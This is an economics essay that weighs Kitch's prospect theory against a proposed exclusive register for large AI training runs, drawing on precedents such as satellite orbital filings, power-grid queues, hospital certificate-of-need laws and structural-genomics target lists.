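People usually defend patents as a reward for inventing. Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, argued that patents also organise the work that follows. Inventors often patent an idea long before anyone can sell it. By Kitch's dates, xerography was patentable in 1937 but had no commercial product until 1950. During those years a patent resembles a mining claim in the nineteenth-century American West. A prospector who found traces of ore on public land could file a claim, keep others off it and find out later whether it was worth digging. Kitch called such an opportunity a prospect, and the argument became known as the prospect theory.

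The theory rests on five premises, though Kitch largely takes the last one for granted:

1. Firms that search in secret waste money. Fishing crews can see one another's boats, but a company can investigate a technology, fail and leave no trace, so the next company repeats the failure. This describes AI experiments well. It describes final training runs less well, because rivals can see the data centres.
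2. An early, public and exclusive right prevents the repetition, because few firms will pay to improve something that they need the owner's permission to sell. B would hardly spend $2 billion on a run that the law forbade. But B would already have paid for most of its experiments by the time A filed.
3. The right must cover improvements that nobody has made yet. The inventor of a copying process that made useless copies could still stop others from selling far better machines based on it. A's claim would likewise have to cover B's version of the model as well as its own.
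4. The owner will develop the prospect sensibly, and will license other firms where they can do the work better, because it profits from both. A would therefore sell B a licence whenever B had the better plan.
5. Winning the right costs little. If developers spend as much competing for the claim as they would have spent on rival runs, it saves nothing.

A miner also had to show some ore before claiming it, and an inventor must describe something that works, however badly. A developer planning a training run has nothing comparable to show. Kitch describes a similar problem with oil. It didn't produce the usual signs at the surface, so companies had to drill expensive wells before they could claim anything. Congress solved this by letting the government lease land to companies before they drilled. If A had to finish its run before claiming it, the claim would come too late to save B's money,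 but if a plan were enough, almost anyone could file.

### Racing for the claim

Kitch developed the theory in response to a 1968 article by the economist Yoram Barzel, who showed that competition can make innovations arrive too early. In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, Haddock retells Barzel's model as a story about land. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. They would earn less today on an empty plot in the West, but that amount rises by 10 every year. The farmer should stay in the East until the western plot also earns 200, and then move.

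But if the first to arrive owns the land, somebody will give up 10 to get there a year early, and somebody else will then go a year before that. With an interest rate of 10%, farming starts ten years too soon, and the losses over those ten years exactly cancel all the later gains from the land.

Barzel suggested in a footnote that a government could avoid such waste by granting or auctioning the exclusive right before anyone spent money on the innovation. A would then have no reason to hurry its run. But if the right went to the first filer, A would have a new reason to hurry its filing. Donald McFetridge and Douglas Smith raised this objection to Kitch in 1980. They argued, as Abramowicz summarises it in *Patent Auctions*, that early patents only move the duplicated spending to the period before the patent.

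The register's requirements would determine what developers spent money on. If it required only a form, they could file through dozens of subsidiaries and lobby over the opening date. If officials wanted evidence of a serious plan, such as a chip contract or results from small experiments, developers would pay to get that evidence sooner. B might rent chips at a high short-term price months before it needed them, or rush experiments it would otherwise have run more cheaply. Since experiments cost developers far more than final runs do, even a small increase in spending on them could cancel the saving.

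Haddock adds a distinction that makes exclusive claims to AI training runs look worse than patents. Giving title to whoever arrives first is most wasteful when people can describe the resource before it is worth using, as they could with the North Sea floor long before anyone drilled there. A government can sell title to such a resource instead. Nobody can describe the important inventions of the next decade in advance, so there may be no workable alternative to rewarding whoever makes them first. "A training run above 10^28 FLOP" is much more like the sea floor, because anyone can describe it years before they can afford it.

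Barzel's result that racing is wasteful assumes that the innovator collects the full benefit of the innovation. AI developers don't, so a race that brings a new model forward may be worth its cost, but a race to submit a registration form has no such benefit.

### What a single holder would do with the claim

Kitch expected the owner of a prospect to develop it well. Merges and Nelson doubted this in *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope* (1990), particularly for cumulative technologies, in which each advance builds on earlier ones. They thought the greater danger was "underfishing", or too little exploration. Nobody knows in advance which improvements are possible, and informed people disagree about where to look. A company that is good at one approach tends to neglect others, and without rivals it can do so safely.

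Their clearest example is the light bulb. In 1891 Thomas Edison's company persuaded a court to enforce its broad patent on carbon filaments. The company's market share rose from 40% to 75%, and the number of firms entering the industry dropped from 26 in 1892 to 8 in 1894. Lamp prices, which had been falling steadily, fell more slowly until the patent expired. In England, where the company's patents were even stronger, work on better filaments almost stopped. Arc lighting developed differently because the company that tried to control it lost its test case, and at one time nearly fifty firms made the equipment.

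Merges and Nelson concede that evidence from a few industries can't settle the question and that rivalry does waste money. They also assume that faster progress is better, which some of the people who signed Pacing the Frontier might dispute. Edison's patent also lasted much longer than any plausible AI claim, and a developer with twelve months of exclusivity has less time to become complacent.

But twelve months is long enough to matter in AI. A already sells a model, and its next one will take some of that model's sales. Economists call this the replacement effect, and it makes an incumbent less eager to improve its product unless a rival threatens to do so first. Abramowicz also points out that a patent gives its holder an option to develop something, and that many such options turn out not to be worth using. Similarly, A might file and then drop the run after disappointing experiments,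 leaving B to wait for a run that won't happen.

Golden (2025), in *Patents' "Self-Consistency" Question*, models how patents on minor advances can interfere with major ones, either by drawing effort away from them or by blocking them. In the model, the diverted effort is fairly limited, but the harm from blocking has no comparable limit when technology is cumulative. An AI claim that needed only a plan would require even less of the filer than a patent on a minor advance, and it could block a whole generation of models.

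### Why A would refuse to license B

The earlier example of competing models shows why A and B might not agree on a licence, even though a licence is supposed to let B pursue a better idea with A's permission and leave both with a profit. A earns $6 billion a year alone, but A and B earn $1.95 billion each if they compete. B would therefore pay at most $1.95 billion a year for a licence, while A would want at least $4.05 billion to cover its lost earnings. They would fail to agree even if bargaining were free and both were honest. Customers would gain $3.45 billion a year from the licence, but they have no part in the negotiation.

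A might license B if B's model reached customers that A couldn't, or if B accepted terms that kept prices high. Kitch also thought a patent holder could share its profits with a rival to keep the rival from developing a substitute. Such a deal between A and B would bring back the antitrust problem the claim was supposed to avoid.

Licensing deals often fail even when they would benefit both parties. The Wright brothers and the rival aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss tried to negotiate a licence but ended up in court. American aircraft manufacturers shared their patents only under government pressure during the First World War. In radio, the Marconi company owned the patent on a two-part vacuum tube and Lee De Forest owned the patent on a much better three-part version. Neither would license the other, so for a time nobody used the better tube. Merges and Nelson found no case in which the owner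 of a broad patent had used tailored licences to coordinate other firms' research effectively.

A government could force A to license anyone who paid a set fee. Kitch opposed such rules because the owner could no longer control who worked on the prospect. B could pay the fee and train its similar model, so the duplication would return.

### Whether racing at least ends the claim sooner

Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, defends the theory against the charge that firms will waste its benefits by racing for patents. A patent won earlier also expires earlier, so competitors in a patent race in effect offer customers an earlier end to the monopoly. Duffy compares this to the economist Harold Demsetz's proposal that companies compete to run a monopoly, such as an electricity supply, by offering customers the best terms.

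An exclusive claim on an AI training run would work differently from an American patent, even if its term also began at filing. A patent lasts up to twenty years from the filing date, and an inventor has to invent something before filing, so rivalry brings forward both the invention and the end of the monopoly. A developer could file an AI claim without doing any work. Rivalry would therefore bring forward the end of the claim but not the model, since the date of a large run depends mainly on when the chips are ready.

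Duffy's argument also depends on the invention becoming free for everyone when the patent expires. A claim on large training runs, however, could go to another developer as soon as it expired. Unless the law allowed only one claim of each kind, some developer would always hold an exclusive right. Abramowicz also objects that Duffy assumes the race ends when someone wins the patent. Rivals may keep spending money to find a way around it, and how easily they can do so depends on what the patent covers.

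### What an AI claim could cover

The obvious way to define an exclusive claim is by an amount of computation, a measure existing laws already use. Suppose developer A claims all training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Developer B could train with 9.9 × 10^26 FLOP, save 1% of its costs and get almost the same model. B could also continue training an older model and argue that this is not a new run. Officials could prevent both by counting all earlier training and setting the threshold much lower, say at 10^26 FLOP. But Epoch AI's projections imply that developers will produce about 170 more models above that level between the start of 2027 and the start of 2030. These would include models for biology, programming and many other uses unrelated to A's plans, and the developer of each one would need permission from whoever held the claim.

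A claim on a capability would be closer to what A wants to sell. A might claim models that can run a company's accounts without supervision. B then trains a general model for programmers and discovers during testing that it can also do this. If this violates A's claim, B has spent $2 billion on a model it can't use. Every frontier developer would face the same risk, because general models learn many skills together. If the claim covers only models deliberately trained for bookkeeping, B can sell its model as a programming assistant and let customers discover that it can keep accounts. Defining the claim by a test score doesn't help much, since B can stop just short of the specified score.

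Courts have struck down patents that claimed a result in this way. Samuel Morse, who invented a telegraph, tried to claim every use of electromagnetism to print characters at a distance. The US Supreme Court rejected that claim because Morse had not shown every method of doing so.

If A claims a method instead, it has to describe the method, which it may not know yet because it is still experimenting six months before the run. A precise description, such as a particular mix of data, reveals some of A's secrets to B and lets B avoid the claim by changing the mix. A vague one, such as reinforcement learning on office tasks, covers work that nearly every developer already does. The same problem arose in the early light bulb industry, when William Sawyer and Albon Man made a bulb with carbonised paper and claimed all carbonised fibrous and textile materials. The Supreme Court held that claim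 invalid in 1895 because most such materials didn't work and only further experiments could show which ones did.

A could also claim a period, such as the exclusive right to start a frontier run between March and May. B would either start on the last day of February, perhaps with a small run that it planned to enlarge, or wait until June. If B started in February before it was ready, the claim would have made its spending more wasteful. A year-long claim would be harder to avoid, but only because it would stop everyone else from training any large model, however different from A's.

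A court can also turn a very broad claim into a very narrow one. George Selden's patent on the automobile described a light petrol engine in general terms, and lower courts twice upheld it. In 1911 an appeals court limited it to the particular type of engine that Selden had used, so a patent that had threatened the whole car industry now applied to almost nobody in it. Investors in B's run would have to guess how broadly a court would read the claim.

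Mining law avoided much of this trouble because officials could measure land. The law limited how far a claim could extend from the place where a miner had found ore. There is no accepted way to measure how different two AI models are, particularly before either exists.

### A twelve-month claim worth $10 billion

Suppose a new law creates an exclusive claim on training runs above 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The first developer to register gets twelve months in which nobody else may start such a run without permission. Filing costs almost nothing and requires only a plan. Developers A and B each intend to train with 10^27 FLOP and are six months from starting.

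Rivals need as long to train as A does, so A's head start is whatever remains of the claim when it begins its run. A full twelve-month head start is worth $10 billion. If sales of a model version halve every twelve weeks, roughly as its share does in the marketplace study by Zhang and colleagues, most of that value comes from the first few months:

| When the holder files | Head start over rivals | Value of the claim |
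|---|---|---|
| On the day its run starts | 12 months | $10 billion |
| 3 months before | 9 months | $9.4 billion |
| 6 months before | 6 months | $8.2 billion |
| 9 months before | 3 months | $5.6 billion |
| 11 months before | 1 month | $2.3 billion |
| 12 months before | None | Nothing |

A would prefer to wait six months and get the full $10 billion, but if B files first, A gets nothing. Filing today would reduce the claim's value to A by only $1.8 billion, so both file as soon as the register opens. C, the entrant, is two years from its first large run and can't use the claim, but it also files because it could sell the claim to A. Companies that don't intend to train anything might file too. If twenty companies file in the first minute and officials choose one at random, each form has a 5% chance of winning a claim worth up to $8.2 billion. Each form is therefore worth up to $410 million,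 which gives every company a reason to submit more.

Suppose instead that the register had opened years earlier and the law allowed only one such claim. A and B would have tried to file before each other until one filed almost a year before its run. Duffy's argument would then hold, because the claim would expire just as both were ready to train, and customers would lose almost nothing. But B would still train as planned, so the claim would save no money.

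If A wins on the opening day, B has to wait six months longer than it planned. Assuming that training costs halve every eight months, a model of the same quality should by then cost about $1.2 billion to train, so B saves about $800 million. B could also train immediately with slightly less than 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would save about $1 billion but produce a weaker model. It saves the full $2 billion only if it cancels the run and finds equally valuable work for the chips.

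A six-month delay before B could offer an equivalent would leave customers without a choice for most of their purchases, because at this rate of decline a version makes 78% of all its sales in its first six months. If sales halved every two years instead, the same delay would cover only 16% of them.

If gains and losses kept the same proportions as in the licensing example, a claim worth $8.2 billion to A would cost customers about $7 billion and B about $3.9 billion. Society would be $2.7 billion worse off before counting what B saved on its run. Even if B saved the full $2 billion, society would still lose about $700 million.

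The true loss could be larger, because the claim would prevent some of the rival releases that draw customers away from existing versions so quickly. Customers would stay with A's model longer because they would have nothing better to buy, and A would be in less of a hurry to replace it.

An exclusive claim looks better if it stops four equivalent runs instead of one. It could then save up to $8 billion, and each additional competitor would probably have cut prices by less than the one before. But five developers would also compete for the claim. If spending money improved their chances in the way the contest formula assumes, they would together spend about $6.6 billion trying to win it.

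## What happened where registers gave early filers priority

Companies have raced for places in registers of satellites and power plants, though nobody has yet done so for AI training runs. In both cases filing was cheap, most claims came to nothing and regulators eventually demanded proof of progress. Two other cases bear more directly on duplicated spending. American states have required hospitals to get approval before repeating a neighbour's investment, and biologists have published lists of the proteins they planned to study so that others could avoid them. Neither the laws nor the lists gave anyone an exclusive claim, but hospitals and scientists that moved first still had an advantage.

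### Satellites that existed only on paper

A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stays over the same spot on the ground. Satellites close together that use the same frequencies interfere with each other, so the orbit has room for only a limited number. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, registers who may use which position and frequency. Governments file on behalf of operators, and a later filer has to avoid interfering with networks that filed earlier. An operator can therefore secure a position before it pays for a satellite, which resembles Kitch's reason for granting patents early.

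Countries with no near-term prospect of launching a satellite began to file anyway, in case they wanted the position later. As *"Paper Satellites" and the Free Use of Outer Space* explains, such a filing blocks a slot that nobody is using. Most of these satellites are never launched, so people call them paper satellites. A paper submitted to an ITU review complained that operators could reserve positions they would never use and transfer them later. The rules didn't require operators to build anything and set no penalty if they didn't.

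Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, turned filing for orbital positions into a business. According to a Tongan presentation to the ITU, the government formed a company called Tongasat in 1988 to do the filing. The company's founder applied for 16 of the 180 slots in March 1990, which outraged many people, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Tongasat planned to license its positions to foreign operators. It later moved an ageing satellite into one of the nine slots that Tonga had sought to use. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reported that doubters could see the satellite as a placeholder to stop the ITU from taking the slot away.

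Tonga was in much the same position as developer C in the twelve-month example, which files a claim it can't use in order to sell it to A. This had some benefits, because a small country earned something from a resource that richer countries were also claiming for free, and some of its slots did get satellites. But an operator that was ready to launch might have had to pay a middleman that had done nothing except file early.

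In 1997 the ITU began requiring filers to identify the companies that would build and launch their satellites. The problem of paper satellites returned when operators started planning constellations of hundreds or thousands of satellites in lower orbits. Zhang (2022) notes in *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* that a single satellite was enough to bring the filing for a whole constellation into use. A conference document published by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) mentions a "resurgence" of paper satellite networks.

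As the ITU (2019) announced, governments agreed that November to add milestones, which are dated proofs of progress that a filer must give to keep its place. De Selding, in *International regulators adopt deployment-milestone regulations for satellite constellations*, wrote that regulators hoped to filter out networks that would reserve spectrum but never get built. An operator that misses a milestone doesn't lose its whole filing, but the ITU reduces the number of satellites it covers:

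| Time after the first seven years | Share of the constellation that must be in orbit | Most satellites an operator can keep on file if it misses the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10% | 10 times the number in orbit |
| 5 years | 50% | Twice the number in orbit |
| 7 years | 100% | The number in orbit |

The ITU's list of these systems includes two American filings, each for 1,584 satellites, that apparently had one satellite in orbit each. If an operator had only one in orbit at the first milestone, on 1 January 2026, its claim would shrink to ten satellites. Another filing, for 1,312 satellites, appears to have had 133 in orbit, just over 10%.

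Milestones shrink an unused claim slowly. An operator has seven years to bring its filing into use and two more before the first milestone, so an inflated filing can last nine years. The reform doesn't seem to have discouraged large filings either. Andrew Falle and colleagues counted filings for more than a million satellites between 2017 and 2022. In October 2023 SpaceX, which already operated the world's largest constellation, filed for 29,988 more satellites through Tonga, as de Selding reported in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network*. SpaceX can launch satellites in large numbers, so the size of its filing doesn't prove bad faith, but an operator that might need a position has little reason to leave it out of a filing.

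Nine years would be far too long for AI, where the median frontier model loses half its share of the OpenRouter marketplace in twelve weeks. Satellite operators can also file through whichever government suits them, as SpaceX did with Tonga, because the ITU's members all recognise one register. An exclusive claim on a national register of training runs would give a developer no rights against a rival that trained in another country.

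### Queues to connect to the power grid

A company that wants to connect a power plant to the American transmission grid has to ask the grid operator to study whether the lines can carry its electricity. Operators traditionally took these requests in the order they arrived. Suppose a line can carry another 500 megawatts and two companies each plan a 400-megawatt solar farm. The company that applied first could use the spare capacity, and the other would have to pay for a bigger line. Companies therefore had reason to apply early for several sites, wait for the studies to show which would be cheap to connect, and drop the rest. Each withdrawal could force the operator to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue.

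KnowledgeLib's *US Interconnection Queue Status (2026)*, which summarises figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that only about 13% of the capacity that entered the queues between 2000 and 2019 reached operation, while companies withdrew 77%. By the end of 2024, about 10,300 projects were waiting, totalling roughly 2,300 gigawatts, well above the capacity of all existing American power plants. The typical wait had grown to more than four years, from less than two for projects built between 2000 and 2007.

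Some withdrawn projects were not speculative. A company often had to join the queue to find out what its connection would cost, and might then withdraw because the cost was too high. Some of the congestion arose because companies could get that information only by joining the register.

In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the transmission grid, issued Order 2023 to replace "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served". The order tried to stop projects from holding a place in the queue with hardly any financial commitment (Clean Power Press, 2025). Operators now study requests in groups and share the cost of upgrades within each group, so a company gains nothing by filing a day before the others. Companies must also show that they control the land and pay deposits that rise as the studies proceed, and they may owe a penalty if they withdraw.

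Many companies then left the queue. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) links the reforms to record withdrawal rates and fewer new requests. According to the American Public Power Association's report on the next edition, withdrawals in 2025 exceeded 750 gigawatts, equal to about a third of the queue at the start of the year. S&P Global (2026) counts more than 1,800 gigawatts withdrawn or terminated since 2020, mostly solar and battery projects. PV Tech's *US grid reforms have boosted project agreement rates* reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie credits the reforms with reducing speculative projects and clearing backlogs.

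The reforms were not the only cause, however. Berkeley Lab also mentions market conditions, and Congress cut tax credits for wind and solar power in 2025. During 2024 the queued capacity of wind, solar and storage fell while that of gas rose by 72%. Stricter filing rules apply to every kind of plant, so they can't fully explain that difference.

It is also too early to say whether serious projects now connect faster. Interconnection.fyi found that plants that began operating in 2025 had waited a median of 5.9 years, up from 5.1 the year before, but they had entered the queue before the reforms. PJM's *Interconnection Reform Progress Fact Sheet* is more encouraging. It reports that PJM, the largest American grid operator, had processed almost 140 gigawatts since 2023 and had about 63 gigawatts of its transitional backlog left in June 2025. But reaching the front of the queue doesn't guarantee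 that a plant will be built. At the end of 2024, projects with 408 gigawatts of capacity had draft or signed connection agreements but were still not operating.

Data centres have created a similar problem among electricity customers, since a developer can ask several utilities for power and build wherever it gets an answer first. In 2025 Ohio's regulators approved terms that require new data centres supplied by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, even if they use less, for up to twelve years. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of those projects probably moved elsewhere, but much of the demand seems to have existed only while requests cost little. The same year, Texas passed a law requiring very large customers to tell the utility about similar requests they have made elsewhere in the state.

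These requests are the closest match to AI training runs, because some come from the same companies and are for the same chips. They also show how little developer B might learn from a free notice of a planned run. If the amount of electricity requested can fall by more than half once companies have to pay for it, B would be unwise to cancel a $2 billion run because A had filed a free notice.

### Hospitals that needed permission to grow

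A certificate-of-need law requires a hospital to get state approval before it adds beds or starts an expensive service such as heart surgery. Officials decide whether the area needs the addition. New York passed the first such law in 1964. In 1974 Congress pushed other states to follow, but it ended that policy in the 1980s. Many states still have some version. The laws don't reward whoever files first, but officials count existing hospitals' capacity against a newcomer, so in practice the laws favour existing hospitals.

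The original argument was about duplication. Insurers and Medicare, the federal programme for older people, used to reimburse much of what hospitals spent, so a hospital could buy the same equipment as its neighbour and pass on the bill. Doctors also influence how much treatment patients receive, so a new surgical department might lead to unnecessary operations.

The laws did little to reduce spending. David Salkever and Thomas Bice found in 1976 that the early ones hadn't reduced hospitals' total investment. Hospitals added fewer beds but spent more on new services and equipment. Developers could respond to limits on training runs in the same way, by spending more on experiments. In 1998, Christopher Conover and Frank Sloan found that long-established laws were associated with about 5% less spending per person on acute care, but they found no significant reduction in total health spending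 per person. They also found no surge in costs after states repealed their laws, which is hard to explain if the laws had been preventing much wasteful duplication.

Defenders of certificate-of-need laws have better evidence on quality. Surgical teams that operate often tend to get better results, and limiting the number of hospitals gives each team more practice. Mary Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues reported in 2002 that Medicare patients' odds of dying after heart bypass surgery were 22% higher in states without these laws. Hospitals in states with the laws also performed many more bypasses on average. But the two groups of states may have differed in other ways. Vivian Ho and colleagues later found that bypass deaths fell in states that dropped their laws, although the advantage over states that kept them didn't last.

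Pennsylvania repealed its law in 1996, and Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad (2010) studied the effect on heart surgery there. By the usual business-stealing argument, a new department wastes money if it mostly takes patients from existing ones, but it can also improve care, because skilled surgeons are scarce and hospitals that face little competition may not make full use of the best ones. After the repeal, patients shifted towards better surgeons. Their paper, *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry*, concludes that the new departments were approximately neutral for social welfare, so the improvement in care was worth roughly what they cost.

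That result doesn't strongly support either side, because the repeal brought no large gain but the apparently wasteful duplication wasn't a net loss either. AI researchers, like the surgeons, take years to train, and rivals compete to hire the best. If C hires a talented researcher whom A has given little to do, C's run could be worthwhile even if its model resembles A's. But the number of people who need bypass surgery is limited, whereas customers can find new uses for AI when it gets cheaper, so entry should do more good in AI than it did in Pennsylvania.

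The best reason for these laws also doesn't carry over to AI. Healthcare Economist's *Certificate of Need Laws and Cardiac Surgery* (2009) argues that they may be a necessary evil where hospitals get paid for each operation, but are useless where providers receive a fixed amount per patient, because those providers have no reason to encourage unnecessary surgery. Medicare paid for 54% of bypass operations. B can't bill an insurer for a redundant model. Its customers choose the model and pay for it themselves, and if they don't want it, B and its investors lose the money.

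### A public list of planned research

The protein lists are the nearest thing to a public notice register for expensive research. A protein's shape helps explain how it functions and how drugs might affect it. Before AI could predict these shapes well, researchers usually had to grow crystals of a protein and study them with X-rays, which could take years. Around 2000, governments began funding large centres to determine the shapes of thousands of proteins, an effort called structural genomics.

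Representatives of these programmes met near Washington in April 2001. They agreed that publicly funded laboratories would publish their targets and progress "to avoid unnecessary duplication of effort", according to *Second International Structural Genomics Meeting*, a record kept by the NIGMS, the US institute that funded the American centres. Listing a protein gave a laboratory no right to stop anyone else from working on it.

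The American centres' lists went into a shared database called TargetDB. According to the NIGMS's *PSI Data Management Workshop*, an account of a 2003 meeting, the centre in Berkeley compared its targets every week with structures that other laboratories had just solved, and it could drop a target if continuing would repeat their work. So Berkeley reacted to finished results, not to other centres' plans. Krieger found that drug companies similarly dropped projects after learning that a rival's drug had failed.

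Considerable overlap remained. *The structural genomics experimental pipeline* (2004) analysed sixteen months of public lists and found that 61% of targets shared at least 30% of their sequence with another listed target. That overstates the duplication, because similar proteins aren't identical and many attempts fail. A target had about a 45% chance of getting through each of four main steps, from copying its gene to growing crystals. If the steps are independent, only about 4% of targets got through all four, so a second laboratory working on a similar protein would usually have been insuring against failure.

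A stricter measure gives a lower figure. Chandonia and Brenner, in *The Impact of Structural Genomics*, counted solved targets that were at least 95% identical to a protein whose structure was already published. Such targets made up 8% of the American programme's structures and 17% of those from all structural genomics programmes. Some laboratories had nearly finished when another solved the structure first, and it was reasonable to complete the work. In other cases the first laboratory had been slow to report its result. Chandonia and Brenner estimated that faster reporting could save at least 4% to 8% of the centres' effort. The American programme was about to receive around $60 million a year, so that would be roughly $2.4 million to $4.8 million a year.

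These figures don't show how much repeated work the lists prevented, because nobody ran the same programme without them. The centres also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. They received public money to cover as many kinds of protein as possible, and a centre that dropped a target could choose from thousands of others. AI developers compete for the same customers and have far fewer profitable alternatives. If even these centres had noticeable duplication despite public lists, a notice register for AI would probably prevent a smaller share of duplicated work.

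### What scientists lose when a rival finishes first

Outside the big centres, structural biologists mostly worked in secret and raced to publish. They had no legal claim to a protein, but journals and colleagues gave more credit to whoever published first. Researchers had to deposit a structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication, so economists could later identify teams that had unknowingly worked on the same protein.

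Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 of these races between 1999 and 2017. In each one, the losing team had deposited its work before the winner's became public. Papers from the losing teams received 21% fewer citations, which left them with 44% of the two papers' total. Scientists expected much worse, according to a survey of 822 of them:

| | What scientists expected | What the records showed |
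|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival gets there first between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

If AI developers are similarly pessimistic, they may rush more than their prospects justify. Accurate information about rivals' plans could calm some developers. But B's fears may be well founded, since a developer that falls slightly behind can lose about half its market share.

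Reputation also affects how much a laboratory gains by being first. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65% of the pair's citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%, less than the loser. If an entrant trains the first model of its kind, customers could likewise wait for a familiar company's version.

The race also made the work worse. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used what scientists knew beforehand about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely to involve a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality on objective measures such as how sharply the structure was resolved.

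Because important proteins might be harder to study, Hill and Stein made the same comparison for scientists at the structural genomics centres, who cared less about publishing first. Among them, quality fell less steeply as a project's promise rose, which suggests that racing causes part of the decline. Hill and Stein also surveyed 8,237 researchers in ten fields and randomly varied how much competition a hypothetical project faced. Researchers who imagined more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

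Other teams usually solved the same protein again, which closed about three quarters of the gap in quality. But they typically had to start almost from scratch, at a cost of about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971. The range is wide because it depends on which repeats count as corrections of rushed work. Even at the low end, rewarding the first team led others to spend heavily on the same proteins.

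A rushed AI model may be easier to repair. Hill and Stein distinguish work that others can build on from work they have to redo. A developer can fix many faults with more post-training, without repeating the original run. But a serious pre-training mistake is more like a bad crystal, because correcting it may mean paying for most of the computation again.

A team that loses a scientific race also loses much less than a developer would by losing an exclusive claim. The team can still publish, and it keeps nearly half of the citations, whereas B in the twelve-month example couldn't start its run without permission. If scientists rush to avoid losing a fifth of their citations, developers would presumably try much harder to avoid losing a year.

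### Scarce orbits and permission to train

In three of these cases, participants claimed far more than they would ever use or complete, and the protein researchers did too. Protein Structure Initiative's *TargetTrack 2000-2017*, the final archive of the American target lists, contains more than 350,000 proteins. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) reports that the programme had determined just over 9,400 structures by its end, fewer than three for every hundred targets. That is a lower success rate than in the grid queues, but the excess claims did little harm because a listed protein remained open to everybody. Claims that are easy to make do much more damage when they exclude other people, as when a paper satellite could block a real one or a speculative solar farm could delay a serious project.

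Satellite and grid regulators had to turn some applicants away. If two operators use the same frequencies from the same orbital position, neither gets a clear signal, and a power line can carry only so much electricity. The regulators could improve the rule for deciding who goes first, or sell the places instead.

AI developers don't face that limit. Two developers can train similar models in the same month without interfering with each other. Chips, electricity and researchers are scarce, but developers already compete for them through prices and contracts, and for electricity through grid queues as well. An exclusive claim would make permission to train scarce and give it to whoever filed first, without adding any chips or electricity. It would be closer to a certificate-of-need law than to an orbital slot, and the hospital evidence gives little reason to expect large savings.

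This would change if governments limited the number of frontier runs, for example because they thought AI was advancing too fast to be safe. Officials would then need some way to choose between developers. The experience with satellites and power plants would become much more relevant, and it is strong evidence against giving places to whoever files first when filing costs little.

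## How registration could protect established developers

A notice register would not legally bar anyone from the market, but it could still help the incumbents, A and B, against the entrant, C. Filing might cost C relatively more, reveal its plans to richer rivals or frighten its investors. The worry is that this would entrench A and B, making it lastingly harder for rivals to enter the market or overtake them for reasons other than the quality of their products.

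### How to measure entrenchment

Entry is the easiest to measure, by counting the developers that reach the frontier for the first time each year. The newsletter Interconnects finds only four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can't download, but far more developers of open-weight models. Turnover among the leaders shows whether other developers can overtake them. It looks low on the OpenRouter marketplace, where Anthropic has usually had the highest revenue, but that may be because Anthropic's models were better.

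Another measure is how far followers lag behind the frontier. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score and the open-weight model's release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Older releases fall in the same range, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The lag also grows each day until a better open-weight model comes out. None had by 3 December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

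Other estimates of the lag range from four to ten months. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months based on how long a task each model can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the longer estimate may be more realistic.

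It is also unclear whether followers are catching up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag falling from nearly ten months in December 2024 to two to three and a half months, but Raschka's list starts with Llama 3.1, which was already close behind, and shows no clear trend. The followers also include Meta and Amazon, which are established and well funded, so the lag is a better guide to how soon customers get an alternative than to whether C could build one.

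Prices above cost are the hardest to interpret. In the earlier example of competing models, B's arrival cut A's margin from 60% to 43%, but developers have to pay for research out of that margin. Goldstein and Salib argue that monopoly power can be essential for encouraging innovation, and that breaking it up could raise prices in the long run. A high margin would be better evidence of entrenchment if it lasted after rivals had matched the model. In September 2026, the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower on one index, according to Mozilla, so some of the leader's higher price was for a better product.

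Researchers could test whether a register had protected established developers by comparing developers just above and just below its threshold, or by checking whether many training runs stopped slightly short of it. But there are so few frontier developers that researchers could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Advantages that incumbents already have

C would be at a disadvantage even without a register. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that the AI supply chain, the economics of development and the belief that bigger models are better all favour established technology companies. The AI Now Institute, which is very critical of those companies, says they lock customers into their existing products.

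In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj think control of complementary assets will keep new developers out, and they doubt that secrecy or patents will do so for long. Complementary assets are the other things a developer needs to profit from a good model, such as computing power, private training data and users whose activity helps improve it. They expected newcomers to end up building applications on the incumbents' models, much as smaller companies write apps for other companies' phones. The large number of competing open-weight developers doesn't fit that prediction very well so far.

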